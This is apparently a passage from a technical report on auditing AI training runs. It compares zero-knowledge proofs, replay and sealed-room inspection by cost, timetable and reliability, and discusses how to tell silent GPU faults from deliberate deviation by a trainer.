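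An auditor can get some evidence about the training data by measuring the model's loss on a specific text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the text, but the same passage may have appeared in another training document. A normal loss doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data.

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, a proof about the finished model refers to the last weights in the public record, so it would connect the result to an audited run. An auditor could try to add *zkLLMPoT* to such a record now, but the two systems commit to weights in different formats, so the trainer would also have to prove that both commitments cover the same model.

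### Choosing a method

An auditor with the right to inspect a company's models should start with plain replay, which takes less work than any proof of the same step and checks more of it. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the effort when the trainer can't let the auditor see the weights and the two sides can't agree on a sealed room. To check only whether a model performs as advertised, a proof about the finished model is enough, and the trainer can skip the demanding preparations for proving the run.

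In the table, "calculated" marks figures derived from the developers' estimates or measurements. The first three rows leave out the trainer's preparations, which add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of the run. Plain replay and the sealed room need some of the same preparations, mainly repeatable arithmetic or a record of the order of operations.

| Method | Question it answers | When | Cost | What the parties must trust |
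|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis proof | Does the declared program run correctly on the committed data and starting weights? | At the first step | $14,000, estimated | Cryptography, the public checker and the network anchor |
| In-training step proof | Did the sampled steps follow the specification? | During or after the run | $12 to $14,000 each, estimated; $42,000 for a batch of 16 million tokens, calculated | The same |
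| Ex-ante attestation | Has the run stayed within its declared limits? | Limit set before the run, checked during it | $15,000 to $25,000 for a compute cap, estimated | The same, with the anchor counting the steps |
| Plain replay | Did the sampled steps follow the declared procedure exactly? | During or after the run | $54 per step of 16 million tokens, calculated | The trainer must trust the auditor with its weights and data |
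| Replay with a tolerance | Did the sampled intervals roughly match the declared training? | After the run | 14.3% extra computation for a fine-tuning job, estimated from measurements | An honest committee majority, a correct tolerance and a large enough deposit |
| Sealed room | Did the sampled work match the declaration and obey the agreed rules? | During or after the run | $160 in computing per step, calculated; no price for the room | Physical security, simple optical parts and each side's own chips |
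| Proof of every step | Did the whole run follow the declared procedure? | After each step | About 15 minutes per step for 10 million weights, measured; $41 billion for Llama 3.1 405B with sampled entries, calculated | Cryptography and the public checker |
| Proof about the finished model | Does the model reach the claimed result on new data? | After training | 41 to 131 seconds per 512 tokens, estimated from measurements | Cryptography and the public checker |

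## Drawing up the audit: budget, timetable and failed checks

A complete audit would combine the three proofs: a genesis proof at the first step, step proofs during the run, and a running total that each step proof compares with the declared limit. For a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, proving would cost between $15,000 and $14 million, depending on what the auditor wants to rule out. Slower training would cost the trainer another $2 million to $10 million. Nobody can order such an audit yet, but the estimates are detailed enough to plan one.

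### The timetable

The plan below divides the run into 1,000 windows of 100 steps. If the run takes 67 days, a new window starts about every hour and a half.

| When | Trainer | Auditor | Hard or impossible to repair later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | Converts its code into a training specification, makes its arithmetic repeatable and rehearses the first step | Installs the network anchor; agrees with the trainer on deadlines and a rule for hardware faults | Traffic from before the anchor worked |
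| Just before | Derives the starting weights from a seed; publishes the opening commitment and the limits | Commits to the audit seeds or names a source of public randomness | Starting weights of unknown origin; a source of randomness missing from the specification |
| First step | Runs the step on the auditor's data and proves it | Draws the data, later the entries, and checks the proof | An undetected error in the specification |
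| Each window | Fingerprints every step, saves the full training state and logs restarts | Freezes the window, reveals the sample, checks the proofs and counts the steps | Missing fingerprints; snapshots the trainer deleted too early |
| End of the run | Publishes the last link and finishes the remaining proofs | Signs the last link and compares the total with the cap | A final state the trainer didn't keep |
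| Afterwards | Keeps occasional checkpoints for an agreed period | Asks any further questions and gives a verdict | Deleted checkpoints |

The trainer can fix most of its omissions only by repeating part of the run. Suppose it notices at step 30,000 that it has saved only the BF16 weights since step 25,000, without the optimiser's state. It would have to go back to step 25,000 and repeat 5 per cent of the run, which would cost about $5 million. If the opening commitment is wrong, the trainer has to repeat the whole run.

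Other mistakes are easy to fix. If the auditor reveals a seed too early, the two sides can draw the sample from public randomness issued after the window is frozen. If the trainer notices missing fingerprints before the freeze, it can rerun those steps and publish the roots late. The auditor can also add challenges while the snapshots exist. But for challenges about the backward pass to take little compute, the auditor must request an extra root per layer before the run.

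### Three audits and who pays for them

The right set of proofs depends on the aim. All three audits below include a genesis proof:

| Aim | Price of proving | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Time on 16,384 GPUs | Chance of missing a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce a compute cap | $15,000–25,000 | 7–12 hours | About 30–45 minutes | 0.1% if the trainer uses twice the declared data; 39% if it uses 10% more |
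| Broad spot check (10,610 mixed challenges) | $340,000 | 7 days | 10 hours | If 1% of steps deviate: almost none if every operation is wrong, 37% if one layer is wrong, 83% if one matrix product is wrong |
| Strong assurance against deviation in 1% of steps (1,000 full-step proofs) | $14 million | 292 days | 18 days | 0.004% |

The prices are estimates by Peigné and colleagues. The times follow from their price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the miss probabilities from their formulas. All these figures assume steps of 2,048 tokens. For a batch of 16 million tokens, a full-step proof would cost about three times as much.

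Slower training costs the trainer $2 million to $10 million in all three cases. Moving from the cap audit to the spot check therefore raises the combined bill by only 3 to 16 per cent, so a trainer that has prepared for the cap audit might as well agree to the spot check too. With strong assurance, the combined bill rises to between $16 million and $24 million, most of it for proving.

The auditor could pay for the proving but can't do it, because the machines that make the proofs handle the weights and data in readable form. Those machines have to belong to the trainer or somebody the trainer trusts. About 100 GPUs working throughout the 67 days could finish the spot check by the end of the run.

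Checking the proofs adds almost nothing to the auditor's budget, because a laptop can check each one in milliseconds and 10,000 in a few minutes. The public record of 100,000 steps contains about 2.4 gigabytes of roots, which a laptop can also process in minutes. The auditor's main expenses are its staff and the network anchor. The proposal gives no price for either, but Cankaya estimates that even simple optical taps would cost millions of dollars.

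### How far the totals could move

Several inputs to these prices are guesses. Changing them one at a time, and then the two worst together, gives:

| Assumption | Compute cap | Broad spot check | Strong assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | $15,000–25,000 | $340,000 | $14 million |
| 50 constraints per multiply-add instead of 90 | $8,000–14,000 | $190,000 | $8 million |
| 150 constraints per multiply-add | $25,000–42,000 | $570,000 | $23 million |
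| A tenth of the assumed proving speed | $150,000–250,000 | $3.4 million | $140 million |
| $4 per GPU-hour instead of $2 | $30,000–50,000 | $680,000 | $28 million |
| Sequences of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048 | Unchanged | $500,000 | $25 million |
| 150 constraints and a tenth of the speed | $250,000–420,000 | $5.7 million | $233 million |

The compute cap doesn't depend on sequence length because the auditor can keep the text for the genesis proof short. GPU prices change the audit's cost in dollars but hardly affect its share of the training budget, since training uses GPUs too.

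Proving speed matters most. Peigné and colleagues take their figure of a million constraints per second from the general performance of one existing zkVM, and they plan to measure the speed for floating-point proofs. Better software may not help much. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes optimisations to zkLLM, the prover for inference, that together reduced the proving time for one layer only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of them made it slower. Special hardware looks more promising, with reported speedups of ten to more than a thousand times over various baselines. But of the twenty hardware designs in the survey, developers had tested only three on neural networks, and they used only convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

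The number of constraints per multiply-add could also fall. Peigné and colleagues hope better circuits will bring it down to between 30 and 50, which would roughly halve the price of every proof.

Sequence length has a larger effect on the trainer's costs. If the slowdown measured on Llama 7B carries over to a $100 million run, increasing the length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raises the cost of repeatable arithmetic by $6.6 million, about nineteen times the price of the spot check.

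The estimate that fingerprinting slows training by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent may be even less reliable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a fine-tuning system by Jin and colleagues that also commits to tensors as it trains, and later reruns sampled blocks in trusted hardware. Jin and colleagues report a slowdown of 11 to 36 per cent. The two designs differ, and an optimised routine may slow training much less. But if fingerprinting slowed a pre-training run by 11 to 36 per cent, the preparations would cost $13 million to $44 million.

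### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't always mean that the trainer cheated. The two sides should agree before the run on how to treat each kind of failure:

| What goes wrong | Possible honest cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The genesis proof fails | A bug in the converter | Void the record, correct the specification and start again |
| A later proof is invalid | A fault in the GPUs that made it | Accept a new proof until the deadline |
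| The trainer can't open an entry or misses the deadline | A lost disk | Reject the run, because excuses would let a cheating trainer pass |
| The anchor counts too many steps | A restart after a crash | Compare the count with the restart log and check the repeated steps |
| A rerun doesn't match the public record | A silent hardware error | Have the trainer locate the error and reproduce it |

The last and hardest case is a silent error, where a chip produces a wrong result without reporting a problem. Peigné and colleagues assume one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours. At the speed Meta achieved, the run would take about 26 million GPU-hours and have 260 to 2,600 errors at the same rates.

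These rates are uncertain. Peigné and colleagues cite *Silent data corruptions at scale* and *Cores that don't count*, two 2021 papers about ordinary server processors rather than GPUs. Meta's experience suggests a much lower rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or seven in the whole run. The true number is probably higher, because Meta counted only errors that interrupted training and smaller ones may have gone unnoticed.

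Even a few errors matter, because the protocol treats a failed rerun as grounds for rejection. Suppose each error falls in a different one of the 100,000 steps:

| Errors in the run | Chance that 10 full-step proofs hit one | Chance that 1,000 full-step proofs hit one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (Meta's rate) | 0.07% | 7% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.996% |

If the proposal's own error rates are right, the strongest audit would therefore reject most honest trainers.

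The GPUs that make the proofs also make calculation errors. A full-step proof takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, so at these rates 7 to 50 per cent of such proofs would contain an error. These errors are only a nuisance, because the trainer can check a proof before sending it and redo the faulty part.

### Telling a fault from a deviation

The trainer can begin by rerunning the step on different machines. If the reruns agree with each other but not with the record, something went wrong in the original run. The trainer can then use the published roots to locate the error, which is in the first layer whose input matches the record but whose output doesn't.

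A hardware error often starts with a single wrong number, whereas a different program or learning rate usually changes most of the numbers. In the earlier two-layer example, one operation correctly output 3, and a flip of one bit in the stored number can turn it into 6. An honest trainer no longer has the tensor containing the 6, but it can search for the error by flipping one bit of the correct tensor at a time, recomputing the root after each flip and comparing it with the published one.

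The search looks affordable. Each 67 MB tensor has about 537 million bits. If each leaf of the Merkle tree holds a row of 16,384 numbers, one GPU could try every bit in about three minutes at the hashing speed that Peigné and colleagues assume. If the chip replaced one number with an arbitrary wrong value, the search would take about 200 GPU-hours and cost $400.

Once the trainer has found the error, it can put the wrong number back and rerun the rest of the step. If all the later roots then match the record, that single wrong number explains the whole discrepancy. The trainer can still produce an ordinary step proof, since 4,605 samples have only about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including the wrong entry.

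This doesn't work for every error, because the search can become too large. A fault inside attention or in a gradient can spread to many numbers before it reaches a tensor with a published root, and a defective chip may produce thousands of wrong results.

Finding the wrong number also doesn't show whether the error was accidental, because a dishonest trainer can change a single number on purpose. Peigné and colleagues therefore propose looking at the pattern of errors. Accidental errors should occur randomly and independently, or coincide with known problems such as overheating or a failing row of memory. Errors that repeatedly appear where they benefit the trainer would look suspicious.

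For such a test, the auditor has to know how many errors are normal. Suppose it samples 1,000 steps and raises the alarm when an unusually large number contain an error. A dishonest trainer deviates in 1 per cent of all steps and manages to disguise every deviation as a fault:

| Genuine errors expected in the sample | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 errors | 0.4% | 98% |
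| 10 | 20 errors | 0.3% | 53% |

The two rows correspond to the lower and upper ends of the proposal's estimate, and at the upper end the test is hardly better than a coin toss.

No accepted test exists because nobody has established how often and in what patterns current GPUs fail, which Peigné and colleagues list as one of their thirteen open problems. Repeatable arithmetic would make these failures much easier to measure, because any difference between two runs of the same step would be an error. Observing ten errors would cost $200,000 to $2 million in reruns if one occurs every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and about $70 million at Meta's rate.

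Until somebody has these figures, the auditor could limit the damage from mismatches without judging their cause. It could accept a mismatch only if the trainer reproduces the published root by changing a single number, and reject the run if it has more than an agreed number of these mismatches. A trainer couldn't use that exception to train on undeclared text or load different weights, because both change far more than one number. But a few hundred well-chosen errors might plant a backdoor, and it's unclear how much else a trainer could do with them.

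### What an auditor can order today

An auditor can't yet get any of the three proofs for a frontier run. But it could ask the trainer to publish hashes of the code, data and starting weights, use repeatable arithmetic where the slowdown is small, and keep full checkpoints. If the trainer agrees to show its weights and data, the auditor can check the run by simply replaying it.

The trainer could also keep these records until provers are ready. At the proposal's storage price, keeping about a thousand full checkpoints would cost $3.4 million a year, or roughly $8.5 million until mid-2029. This is risky because later provers may need fingerprints in a different format. The records would also lack a network anchor, so the auditor would have no independent evidence of when the computation happened.

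Companies are already testing hardware for verifying simpler claims. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot on two servers with eight H100s each, which independent testers are meant to attack. The pilot covers where the chips are, what they are used for and which model is loaded on them, but not how the model was trained.

Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by around June 2029, but they don't divide this period into stages. A delay in developing fast repeatable attention, matching network packets to tensors, or producing a working proof of the backward pass would delay the whole project. Even if all three succeed, the first usable version wouldn't cover most frontier models.

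The estimate looks optimistic given what has been published since June. No prototype of the complete design seems to have been published. In October, *zkLLMPoT* called proving every backward pass of a large language model "impractical with current techniques". Sampling avoids proving every pass, but each sampled step still needs a working proof. In November, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* said there was no known published design that commits to tensors as they cross the network, and its roadmap lists such commitments as a long-term goal.

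Specialists had a similar view of the wider field at the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to verify AI development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, one of the organisers, describes many approaches as "not yet ready to deploy at scale". Participants thought current methods could feasibly prove which version of a model is running. They named evidence about training, including the amount of computation, as a direction for future research.

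Hardware verification may be ready sooner than the six to ten years Peigné and colleagues give for special verification chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme it describes would combine narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run confidential computations. If that shorter estimate is right, zero-knowledge proofs would not clearly be ready sooner, and the reason to choose them would be to keep the trainer's secrets.

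The proposal's follow-up project is small. According to its page on Manifund, one of the three authors asked for about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months to design protocols, attack them and write machine-checkable proofs of their properties. The first goal is to prove a limit on the computation used in pre-training. Manifund has approved the grant, but the page lists no results yet.

The project's stated main risk is that robust protocols will be too expensive and affordable ones vulnerable, and the estimates above already show signs of this. When 1 per cent of steps each contain a single wrong matrix product, the spot check usually misses the errors, while the audit that almost always catches them would cost more than twice as much as the training run under the pessimistic assumptions. If the project fails in this way, the applicant expects to map how much security each level of spending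 provides, and perhaps to prove that some combinations of security and cost are impossible.
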